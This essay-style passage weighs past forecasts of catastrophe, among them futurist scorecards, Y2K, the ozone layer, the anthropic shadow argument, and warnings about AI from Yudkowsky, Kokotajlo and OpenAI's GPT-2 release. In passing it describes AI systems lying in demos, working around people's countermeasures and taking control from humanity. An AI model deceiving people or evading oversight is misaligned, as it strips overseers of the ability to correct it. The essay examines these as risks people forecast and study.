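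These cases still show how much a score depends on the standard. A list might record both "machines will put weavers out of work" and "machines will ruin society" as fear of the loom, though only the first came true. Victorian doctors worried that train travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers protested against overhead wires after several people were electrocuted. Critics sometimes say that people thought railways or electricity would end the world, but these were fears of local harm, some of them reasonable, and we can learn little from them about how often predictions of extinction fail.

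### Warnings that came true

A critic who accepted only exact forecasts would also reject most of the famous successful warnings. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned a conference of central bankers that the way banks and funds paid managers encouraged them to take hidden risks of rare but severe losses. He said banks might stop lending to one another and that a full financial crisis could follow. Both happened in 2007 and 2008, but he had not given a date or a probability.

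Bill Gates said in a 2015 talk that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus. Covid-19 appeared less than five years later. But Gates was comparing the risk from a virus with the risk from a war, and he didn't say when a pandemic would come. If his warning and Rajan's are too vague to count as successes, then Morgenthau's shouldn't count as a failure, because it is vague too.

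CSIS lists a pandemic warning among the false ones. In 2019 a commentator predicted that the next pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Lewis answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. Governments reported roughly that many deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. The commentator may have overstated the toll on either figure, but a pandemic began within about a year of the warning. A fair assessment would score the prediction of a pandemic separately from the prediction of its death toll.

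### How to draw a fair sample

Lists made from memory are unreliable because people remember the examples that suit their argument. Suppose 20 out of 100 warnings came true. A critic who remembers 2 of the successes and 40 of the failures will conclude that about 5 percent of warnings come true. A campaigner who remembers 16 of the successes and 8 of the failures will conclude that two-thirds do.

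*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examines 88 cases in which regulators had supposedly overreacted to a minor or nonexistent risk. The cases came from the policy literature and interviews with specialists. According to Irish Environment, only four were real false alarms: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation, and the corn disease Southern leaf blight. In about 30 cases the evidence showed a real risk. In the others, the evidence was still unclear or there were problems with how people had defined the risk.

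Most of the entries on this list did not hold up as false alarms, which is a good reason to check a critic's list before using it. But the result doesn't mean that 84 out of 88 warnings are right, because the researchers started from cases that somebody had called false alarms, and many of the 84 were undecided.

Histories of neglected dangers have the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examines hazards to health and the environment. In their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner say that most of the report's cases involved early warnings but no preventive action. An author who starts from a known disaster and searches backward will usually find somebody who warned of it, but won't learn how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster.

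A fairer sample would start from a source compiled before the outcomes were known, such as every issue of a science magazine from 1950 to 2000. One researcher would copy out every warning of a danger that could kill more than a million people, with its date, its conditions, and whether the writer said "will" or "could". A second would score the outcomes without knowing who gave the warnings, and mark some as unresolved. A third would list the disasters of that size and look for warnings before each one, so that the sample also included disasters nobody had warned about.

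Nobody seems to have done this for global catastrophes. Even if someone did, the sample could not contain a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The researchers could still learn how often experts are right about disasters that leave survivors.

### Scoring the futurists

The closest existing work covers predictions about technology in general, many of them hopeful. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked at predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of their field. They were famous for their stories, so he was not selecting people known for good forecasts.

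He commissioned the research group Arb to collect as much of their nonfiction as it could, which came to about a third. Arb extracted the predictions and had contractors help score them. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead, and the percentages leave out the ambiguous ones. The last column, calculated from Karnofsky's counts, shows how often predictions about technology's effects on the economy or culture were right.

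| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | What technology could do | Effects on economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected vehicles that hovered a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly good and Heinlein's poor. He concluded that thoughtful people can say something useful about the distant future, which supports his view that AI may make this the most important century in history.

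The programmer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil was right 7 percent of the time, Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 percent on the same list of predictions that Luu scored.

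The disagreement comes partly from the choice of people and partly from the scoring. Luu objects that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which should count as misses. If every ambiguous prediction counts as wrong, Asimov's score falls to 35 percent, Clarke's to 40 percent and Heinlein's to 28 percent. These are minimum scores, because some of those predictions were unclear rather than wrong. Luu also found that Arb had marked as right some statements that were too vague to be predictions, such as one that computers "may well" foster human creativity.

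Arb also made mistakes in the other direction. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that Arb marked this wrong, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a small test in which Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. Ten of these predictions matched Arb's, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb. Programs like this could make it practical to score a large, fair sample of past warnings, though someone would still have to decide what counts as right.

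Luu also looked briefly at pessimists and found them no more accurate than optimists. Ehrlich opened his 1968 book by predicting famines in the 1970s. When they didn't come, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Kurzweil has likewise kept postponing the date when he expects human life expectancy to become unlimited. Both expected a trend to continue until it transformed the world, and they differed mainly in whether they expected the result to be good or bad.

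A warning of AI catastrophe combines three claims: that superintelligence is possible, that it will come soon, and that it will kill everyone. *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become possible, often expected it too early, and could not predict its long-term effects on society. Karnofsky's counts support the part of this impression that they cover. The three writers together were right in 51 percent of their predictions about what technology could do and 35 percent of those about its effects.

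Judged by that record, the claim that superintelligence is possible deserves the most trust, and the claim about its consequences deserves the least. But a forecast that superintelligence will be safe is also a claim about its consequences, so these figures don't support critics who are confident that AI will turn out well.

### How declinism compares with AI warnings

The table compares warnings of American decline with warnings about AI.

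| | Warnings of American decline | Warnings of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The country loses rank or share | AI kills everyone or permanently takes control |
| Mechanism | Overspending, slow growth, stronger rivals | Systems more capable than people pursue goals that nobody intended |
| Precedents | Britain and other great powers | None |
| Who warns | Historians, economists, politicians | AI researchers, including some who build the systems, and outsiders |
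| Usual trigger | A setback, such as a lost war or a recession | An advance in AI |
| Time scale | Decades | A few years to several decades |
| Recovery | Often possible | Impossible after extinction |

How much a fear counts as evidence depends on what triggered it. The Wilson Quarterly traces predictions of American decline back to the economic downturns of 1873, 1893 and 1929. A recession makes people gloomy whether or not the country is in lasting decline, so their gloom is weak evidence of lasting decline. People have become more worried about AI as the systems have become more capable. Greater capability doesn't show that AI will escape control, but it is one of the things that would have to happen first.

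The lack of precedents makes AI warnings harder to confirm or dismiss than warnings of decline. Great powers do lose their lead, so people who predict American decline can cite past cases, and the argument is mostly about timing. No technology has ever killed everyone, but people have also never shared the world with machines more intelligent than themselves. Anyone who calculates a base rate from earlier technologies is assuming that this difference doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute.

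Irreversibility makes a catastrophe worse, though not more likely, and removes the chance to learn from the first failure. By contrast, American leaders who misjudged Iraq were able to change their strategy four years later.

The warnings most like today's came from nuclear scientists. Szilard had thought of the chain reaction before he warned about the cobalt bomb, and veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public. They understood the technology they said could destroy civilization. The fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth is much less similar. Opponents sued to stop the collider in 2008, but most of them were not physicists, and the experts had examined the danger and ruled it out. AI experts have reached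 no such agreement, and the typical researcher in the 2022 survey did not rule out extinction.

The nuclear comparison gives us one case, or a few if we count each nuclear danger separately, which is too few to estimate a base rate. It is still useful because people can study in some detail why the predicted war didn't happen.

### What made past warnings fail

In The American Interest, Friedberg asked whether the conditions that had saved American primacy still held. The same question applies to every past warning on the critics' lists, and what saved people varied from case to case.

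The United States kept its primacy partly because its rivals were weaker than they looked. Warnings about AI could fail in a similar way if progress stalls before the systems become dangerous. Progress did stall during the "AI winters", when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised and funding fell. It could stall again, but the earlier stalls are a poor reason to expect this, because AI now earns a great deal of money and keeps improving.

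The predicted famines and shortages failed to appear mainly because people adapted. Farmers planted more productive varieties of wheat and rice. When a metal became scarce, its price rose, so companies looked for more of it or used something else. Palladium magazine describes how wealthy countries cleaned up industrial pollution with air scrubbers, better incinerators and lined landfills, and made these improvements mandatory in the 1970s. In all these cases the problem grew slowly enough for people to notice it, and if one remedy failed, they could try another.

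Adaptation would work against AI dangers if systems first failed in small ways that engineers could study and correct, as Bailey expects. It would not work if the first serious failure left no chance to correct it. Landau-Taylor attributes this second view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for many years and thinks people must get a superintelligence's goals right on the first try. A capable AI system might also notice people's countermeasures and work around them, which a copper shortage can't do, and price signals can't fix that problem. People could use other AI systems to help, but only if they could trust those systems.

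Some warnings failed because the proposed mechanism didn't work. Wind would have spread cobalt fallout unevenly, and physicists could show that the collider was safe. An equally clear demonstration for AI would be the best reply to the warnings, and it would make their record irrelevant. Gary Marcus's complaint that the warnings lack a mechanism is a step toward such a demonstration, but it leaves open whether a mechanism exists.

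Mueller thinks the nuclear warnings did not come true because of restraint, and he quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." Earlier attempts at restraint, such as the League of Nations and the limits on warships that governments agreed to after the First World War, did not prevent the Second. Nuclear weapons were easier to restrain because a government that used them could expect retaliation, and no company could sell them to the public. AI developers expect customers, and a firm that holds back may lose them to a competitor. But training the most advanced systems takes large data centers, which governments can find and regulate.

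If Mueller is right about restraint, the absence of nuclear war is a reason to think people can prevent an AI catastrophe, provided they decide to. Bailey uses the same absence of war to argue against pausing AI research. But if restraint kept Russell's prediction from coming true, Bailey's first example supports some restraint on AI.

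## Warnings that prevented the disaster, and disasters that leave no one to record them

A *self-defeating warning* leads people to prevent what it predicts. If a forecast of famine leads a government to store grain and nobody starves, a list of failed predictions will include the forecast as a false alarm, even though the forecaster was right about the danger. Anyone who judges AI warnings by the record of earlier warnings needs to know how many of the apparent false alarms were self-defeating.

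### Huntington's case for worrying

Huntington (1988), in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, argued that the declinists kept being wrong because each alarm they raised helped prevent the decline they predicted. Declinism was therefore a theory that "has to be believed to be invalidated", in a phrase Edelman quotes. Huntington thought the country was unlikely to decline as long as its people periodically became convinced that it was about to.

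Edelman links this to the French historian Marc Bloch, who wrote of a "paradox of prevision", or foresight, in his notes for an unfinished book on historical method. A statesman who foresees a bad outcome can act to avoid it, and his forecast then turns out wrong because he made it. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, by contrast, has no effect on whether the eclipse happens.

Bloch argued that forecasts can defeat themselves. Huntington made the stronger claim that predictions of American decline regularly had done so. His claim is true only if the predictions caused Americans to act and their actions kept the country ahead.

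Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had responded by setting up NASA and passing the National Defense Education Act, which paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. Phenomenal World argues that the scare also built support for economic growth, military procurement and public investment, and the near-stagnation of the 1950s gave way to the long boom of the 1960s. Part of the alarm was false. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on a missile gap, later suspected that he and others had "distorted the facts and created a myth".

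It is much less clear that the American response to Sputnik kept the United States ahead. Soviet growth slowed sharply in the 1970s because of domestic economic problems, so Samuelson's forecast would probably have failed even if Americans had ignored the satellite.

The alarm of the late 1970s had a less orderly result. The Committee on the Present Danger told newspapers and Congress that the Iranian Revolution was the start of a Soviet offensive. Huntington was among the Democrats who encouraged this scare, which he could later count as useful under his own theory. Military spending rose under Reagan, but his economic adviser William Niskanen called the defense budget "little more than a stapled package" of the armed services' requests. According to Phenomenal World, even the Pentagon's official history doesn't settle whether the buildup answered a Soviet threat or served the arms industry.

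The dollar is a better example from the same years. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, began raising interest rates to painful levels, partly because foreign holders were losing confidence in the currency. Inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983. People who had predicted the dollar's ruin may have been right about where it was heading before Volcker acted.

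Huntington's theory is weakest at explaining the two events that did most for American primacy, the Soviet collapse and Japan's crash. Edelman blames Japan's long slump on the government's failure to deal with weak banks, an overbearing bureaucracy, heavy regulation and inflexible business methods. American alarm caused none of these, though it may have contributed indirectly to both events. The arms race strained the Soviet economy, and in 1985 American worries about trade deficits led to an agreement that pushed up the yen. Japan's central bank then cut interest rates, which helped inflate the bubble. But damage to rivals is a different mechanism from the American renewal Huntington expected.

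The timing is also wrong for the fifth of his waves. Paul Kennedy's book came out in late 1987, Japanese share prices peaked at the end of 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Any American reforms the book inspired had very little time to work.

Fear of Japan did produce a response in at least one industry. Robert Noyce of the chipmaker Intel had warned of Japanese competitors that "they are out to slit our throats". He later led Sematech, a research consortium jointly funded by American chip companies and the Defense Department, and American firms regained the largest share of world chip sales in the early 1990s. How much Sematech contributed is still disputed. Phenomenal World describes the wider recovery of American manufacturing as a search for profit, which companies would have had reason to pursue without the declinists.

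Alarm therefore led to some reforms, but the United States would probably have kept its primacy in most of these waves without them. Huntington's theory can also undermine itself if it reassures enough Americans, because they then have less reason to respond to the next warning. Tom Donilon, a former national security adviser to President Obama, quoted it in 2014 as a reason for confidence.

### When belief makes the prediction come true

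Edelman had the opposite worry, that believing in decline could cause it. He argued that if American officials stop thinking of their country as the leading power, they will rule out policies that need American leadership and wait for other governments to act first. Kagan, in *Not Fade Away*, asked whether Americans were in danger of "pre-emptive superpower suicide" out of a misplaced fear of decline.

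Edelman accepted that alarm could also lead to renewal. A forecast of decline can help prevent it if leaders respond by strengthening the economy, or help cause it if they give up commitments they could have afforded. AI warnings can also work either way, because a government that hears that superintelligence is close may regulate it or may hurry to build it before a rival does.

### The Y2K bug

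Many early computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory. On January 1, 2000, such a program would take 00 to mean 1900. It would have calculated the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34 on December 31, 1999, and as 00 − 65 = −65 the next day. Experts warned that such errors could disable banks, power grids and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide on repairs, and only scattered faults occurred when the new year came.

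Many programmers believe their work prevented a Y2K disaster, while skeptics believe there would have been none anyway. The best evidence comes from countries and organizations that did little to prepare. Italy, South Korea and Russia made far less effort than the United States, Britain and Australia, where many small businesses and schools also hardly prepared. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that none of these less prepared countries or organizations had serious trouble. If the strongest warnings had been right, there should have been blackouts in at least some of these places.

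But the comparison is imperfect. Countries that spent little often depended less on old, custom-written software. They also benefited from repairs made for others. For example, a power company in Milan could install a program that its supplier had already fixed for customers in Ohio. Bank supervisors in most rich countries made large banks test their systems, so there was no unprepared large bank to compare them with.

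The Y2K bug caused real failures. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. On December 28, 1999, thousands of card terminals in British shops stopped working because they checked dates a few days ahead. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000, and more than 150 of them wrongly received low-risk results from a test for Down syndrome.

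Without the Y2K repairs, many large organizations would probably have had expensive failures. The forecasts of general collapse were probably exaggerated, since the places that did the least repair work had almost as few problems as the rest. A critic who calls Y2K a false alarm is right about those forecasts but wrong about the warning that old software needed fixing.

### The ozone layer

The case that a warning prevented disaster is much stronger for the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

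In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, a larger loss than models had predicted. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which first limited CFCs and later phased them out.

Researchers have to use computer models to estimate what would have happened if the world had kept using CFCs. In the best-known estimate, published in 2009, a team led by Paul Newman of NASA assumed that production would have grown by 3 percent a year. They found that the world would have lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2065, the midday summer sun in a city like Washington would have burned skin in about five minutes. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds and colleagues estimated that the Antarctic ozone hole would already have been 40 percent larger by 2013. Their figure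 depends less on guesses about industrial growth, because it covers only years that had already passed.

Other people can check the important steps in these models by measurement, which matters to a skeptic because the models come from the same scientific community that gave the warning. The amount of CFCs in the air stopped growing in the 1990s and then fell, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. When emissions of one CFC unexpectedly rose again after 2012, scientists detected the change in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

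### Telling a prevented disaster from a mistaken warning

Any failed forecaster can claim, even without evidence, that the warning prevented the disaster. *The Canard of Decline* (The American Interest, 2013) complains that declinists tell a story that is meant to change behavior and that no evidence can refute. Huntington's theory makes this worse because it lets a declinist claim success whether or not the country declines.

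When people make a serious effort to prevent a disaster and it doesn't happen, that is weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would cause a disaster 90 percent of the time if nobody responded and 20 percent of the time if people responded well. If nobody responds and nothing happens, her belief in the danger should fall to 9 percent. If people respond well and nothing happens, it should fall only to 44 percent. But the good outcome still doesn't make the danger more likely than she thought before, so a forecaster who wants credit for preventing a disaster needs other evidence.

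A warning deserves credit for preventing a disaster only if we can trace a later action that addressed the cause the forecaster described. The Montreal Protocol was such an action because it phased out the gases that Molina and Rowland had blamed for ozone loss. Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast doesn't meet this test. People did help to prevent the famines, but Norman Borlaug's high-yielding wheat was already spreading in India and Pakistan when Ehrlich's book came out in 1968.

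If a warning was right, places that ignored it should usually have done worse than places that acted. This test counts against the strongest Y2K forecasts. It can't be applied directly to ozone depletion or any other danger that affects the whole planet at once, so in those cases the comparison has to come from a model.

Near misses help in such cases, because they show the predicted mechanism at work on a smaller scale. The ozone hole was one. Another came in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. The incident suggests that the danger Russell and Morgenthau worried about was real, though their warnings had nothing to do with Petrov's decision.

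The forecaster should also have stated in advance what would prevent the disaster. "This will happen unless we stop making CFCs" is a different forecast from "this will happen", and adding the "unless" after the date has passed changes the forecast. Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent a large rise in the world's death rate, so he can't claim that people prevented it.

Researchers can still meet this last requirement for AI. An estimate like Hubinger's will be easier to judge in ten years if it comes in two versions, one assuming companies and governments do little about safety and one assuming they do a lot. It would help even more to say which smaller failures should appear first if the danger is real.

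### The anthropic shadow

People who prevent a disaster can argue about it afterward, but human extinction would leave nobody to do so. Unlike famines, which historians can count, a human extinction could never appear in the historical record, however likely one had been. The bias that arises when some outcomes would leave no observers is called *observation selection*.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this bias makes people underestimate the risk of extinction. Its simplest example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose the eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity would have a 10 percent chance of surviving it.

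Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth. An eruption occurs on 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. Everyone survives on the 500 planets without an eruption. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9.1 percent, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors estimated the risk from their own planets' histories, their estimates would average 9.1 percent, but the true risk is 50 percent, 5.5 times as high.

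In symbols, if the eruption has probability *P* and people survive it with probability *Q*, the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

The gap is larger for deadlier events. If nobody ever survives the eruption, *Q* is zero, and no inhabited planet has one in its past, whatever the value of *P*. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot reliably estimate the chance of an event that nobody could survive from history. On this view, a clean record is much weaker evidence about extinction than about smaller disasters, which people could have survived and written down.

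The argument applies mainly to natural dangers whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem, because astronomers can search for asteroids directly and observe stars exploding in other galaxies, too far away to have wiped out humanity.

Ćirković and colleagues also used the argument against a well-known defense of particle colliders. Physicists had pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any collider can reach, without destroying either. But if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it.

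Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already got around this problem by using the Earth's age. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, before such an event could stop them from forming. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 95 percent confidence, that such events happen on average less than once every 2.5 billion years in any one region.

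### Why survival may be good evidence after all

More recent critics think the anthropic shadow is a mistake. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic in the volcano example but rejects the conclusion. He argues that Ćirković and colleagues overlook what we can learn from humanity's survival. If deadly eruptions were common, humanity would probably not have lasted this long, so its survival is evidence that they are rare.

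An extended version of the example has two groups of 100,000 planets. In each million years, an eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening on planets in the first group and a 1 in 11 chance on planets in the second. In both groups, people survive each eruption 10 percent of the time. The table shows what remains after 11 million years.

| | Chance of 1 in 2 | Chance of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
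| Still inhabited | 139 | 39,104 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Suppose the people on one of these planets find traces of exactly one eruption, which suggests a chance of 1 in 11. They should trust this record, even though the factor of 5.5 might make them suspect that the true chance is 1 in 2. Such a record is more common among surviving dangerous planets (39 percent) than among surviving safer ones (10 percent), but so few dangerous planets survive that nearly 99 percent of the 3,909 inhabited planets with exactly one past eruption are of the safer kind.

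The dispute is over whether our own survival counts as evidence. A defender of the anthropic shadow can say that it doesn't, because we could never have observed anything else, and would therefore compare only the 39 percent with the 10 percent. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so she can treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason for them to conclude differently just because they are the survivors.

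He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and that his view depends on one side of that debate. Still, it would be strange if two people with the same information about volcanoes had to disagree about them because one lived on Mars. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on an online forum, also concludes that the simple historical estimate is probably fine, but expresses worry that so many intelligent people thought otherwise.

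If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival puts a useful upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. He discusses a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who took our species to be about 200,000 years old. If natural causes had a 7 in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, it would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving that long.

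This is little comfort about AI, because humanity spent almost all of those 200,000 years without it. People have lived with highly capable AI for only a few years, and surviving those years would be weak evidence of safety even without observation selection.

The argument matters more for nuclear war. If Thomas is correct, humanity's survival to 2000 counts against Bertrand Russell's odds, though a defender of Russell could object that nobody would have been left to prove him right. Even if Thomas is wrong, most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them, so eight decades without one are still some evidence about the risk.

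Observation selection doesn't affect the record of American decline, whichever side is right about the anthropic shadow. If the United States had lost its primacy in 1975, historians would have written about it, as British historians did about Britain. The record has a more ordinary bias, because it comes from a country that is still in first place. Spanish writers correctly warned around 1600 that their empire was in decline.

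## The records of people who warn about AI catastrophe and of their critics

Famines and volcanic eruptions are at best indirect evidence about AI. Earlier warnings about AI are a closer comparison, and critics say those warnings already have a bad record. In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, said that campaigners for AI safety had a "crying wolf problem". People were starting to discount their predictions, he said, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The complaint is unfair to most campaigners, who had not predicted that those systems would end the world.

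### Four kinds of statement

Some people who warn about AI have predicted a catastrophe by a certain date. Others have forecast what AI systems will be able to do or how they will misbehave. Many have only called for caution because something might go wrong. If they don't say when it might happen or how likely it is, no later event can prove them wrong.

Much of the record comes from two men. Eliezer Yudkowsky has been making predictions since the 1990s, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects some of his worst predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group. His *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes how AI might develop in each year up to 2026. *AI 2027*, a similar scenario from April 2025 on which he was lead author, ends with AI systems able to take control from humanity. The table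 gives examples of each kind of statement.

| Kind | Statement | Year | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated catastrophe | Yudkowsky, on nanotechnology able to destroy the planet: "no later than 2010" | 1999 | Wrong |
| Dated catastrophe | Coxon, on what AI developers believe: it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | 2026 | Open |
| Capability | Yudkowsky, on his own team's AI: it would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020" | 2001 | Wrong |
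| Capability | Kokotajlo, on 2026: "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | 2021 | Right |
| Capability | Anthropic: "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | 2025 | Due within months |
| Misbehavior | *AI 2027*, on late 2025: "In a few rigged demos, it even lies in more serious ways" | 2025 | Right |
| Misbehavior | *AI 2027*, on ordinary use in late 2025: "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024" | 2025 | Doubtful |
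| Call for caution | OpenAI, on GPT-2: "we are not releasing the trained model" | 2019 | Nothing to score |
| Call for caution | Open letter asking for a pause: "profound risks to society and humanity" | 2023 | Nothing to score |

Only one of the catastrophe predictions covered here has failed, and Yudkowsky made it about nanotechnology when he was about 20. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. People who warn about AI catastrophe therefore don't have a long list of failed predictions about it, but they have no successful ones either. Those who never give a date have made no prediction that could have failed by now.

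### GPT-2 and the pause letter

The false alarm that critics mention most often is about GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it needed several tries and sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model and release a much smaller one. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages, but it did not mention extinction. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

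Many researchers objected within days to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language were mostly critical, because they thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. Packt Hub collected similar reactions from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for the company, because the work was good, withholding it made it look more important, and OpenAI got to talk about saving the world.

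OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first was 8 percent of the full model's size and the next about a quarter, and outside institutions studied the risks in the meantime. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Those nine months are a weak test because OpenAI withheld the full model throughout. The years after November 2019, when anyone could download it, are a better one. No flood of fake news from GPT-2 followed. OpenAI was probably too cautious about that model, but it was more accurate about where the technology was heading. It wrote that November that misuse would become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable and coherent. Even Philip Ball, who calls the talk of extinction a fantasy, now lists fraud and political deepfakes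 among AI's real dangers.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of the people behind the 2019 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. A critic can fairly count GPT-2 against them as a mild false alarm about spam and fake news. That false alarm is much weaker evidence about their warnings of catastrophe, which are about far more capable systems.

Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter of March 2023, which Bailey was answering. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that the letter's language closely resembles that of the warnings of 2026. The companies did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. But the signers had not predicted one by any date, and even a small chance of disaster could have been reason enough to sign.

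Some calls for caution look excessive in hindsight. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to pause or withdraw any such model that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above that threshold, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and it caused no disaster. The proposal was a policy rather than a forecast, but if a group repeatedly sets its thresholds too low, people have a reason to discount the next one it proposes.

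### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Garfinkel wrote his critique after Yudkowsky published an essay giving humanity almost no chance of surviving AI. He argued that readers should not give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than those of other people who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

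Two of his examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected dangerous nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it a "virtual certainty" that someone would deliberately misuse it. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers taking a deep new insight to a basement and writing an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson thought that computing power and data would matter more. He was closer to the truth, because today's systems need enormous amounts of both. But Hanson, the skeptic in that debate, also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

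Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked and expected Yudkowsky's record to look better in a full survey. After a long discussion of the post, Garfinkel conceded that he had not shown how to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's early insights, but he still thought the failures showed a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. When some readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad school essay, Garfinkel answered that very few people that young found an organization and spend years trying to stop a technology from killing everyone.

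The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. More cautious researchers have better records partly because they have made few large claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he preferred to correct for that and keep taking Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, since much of the field had moved toward them.

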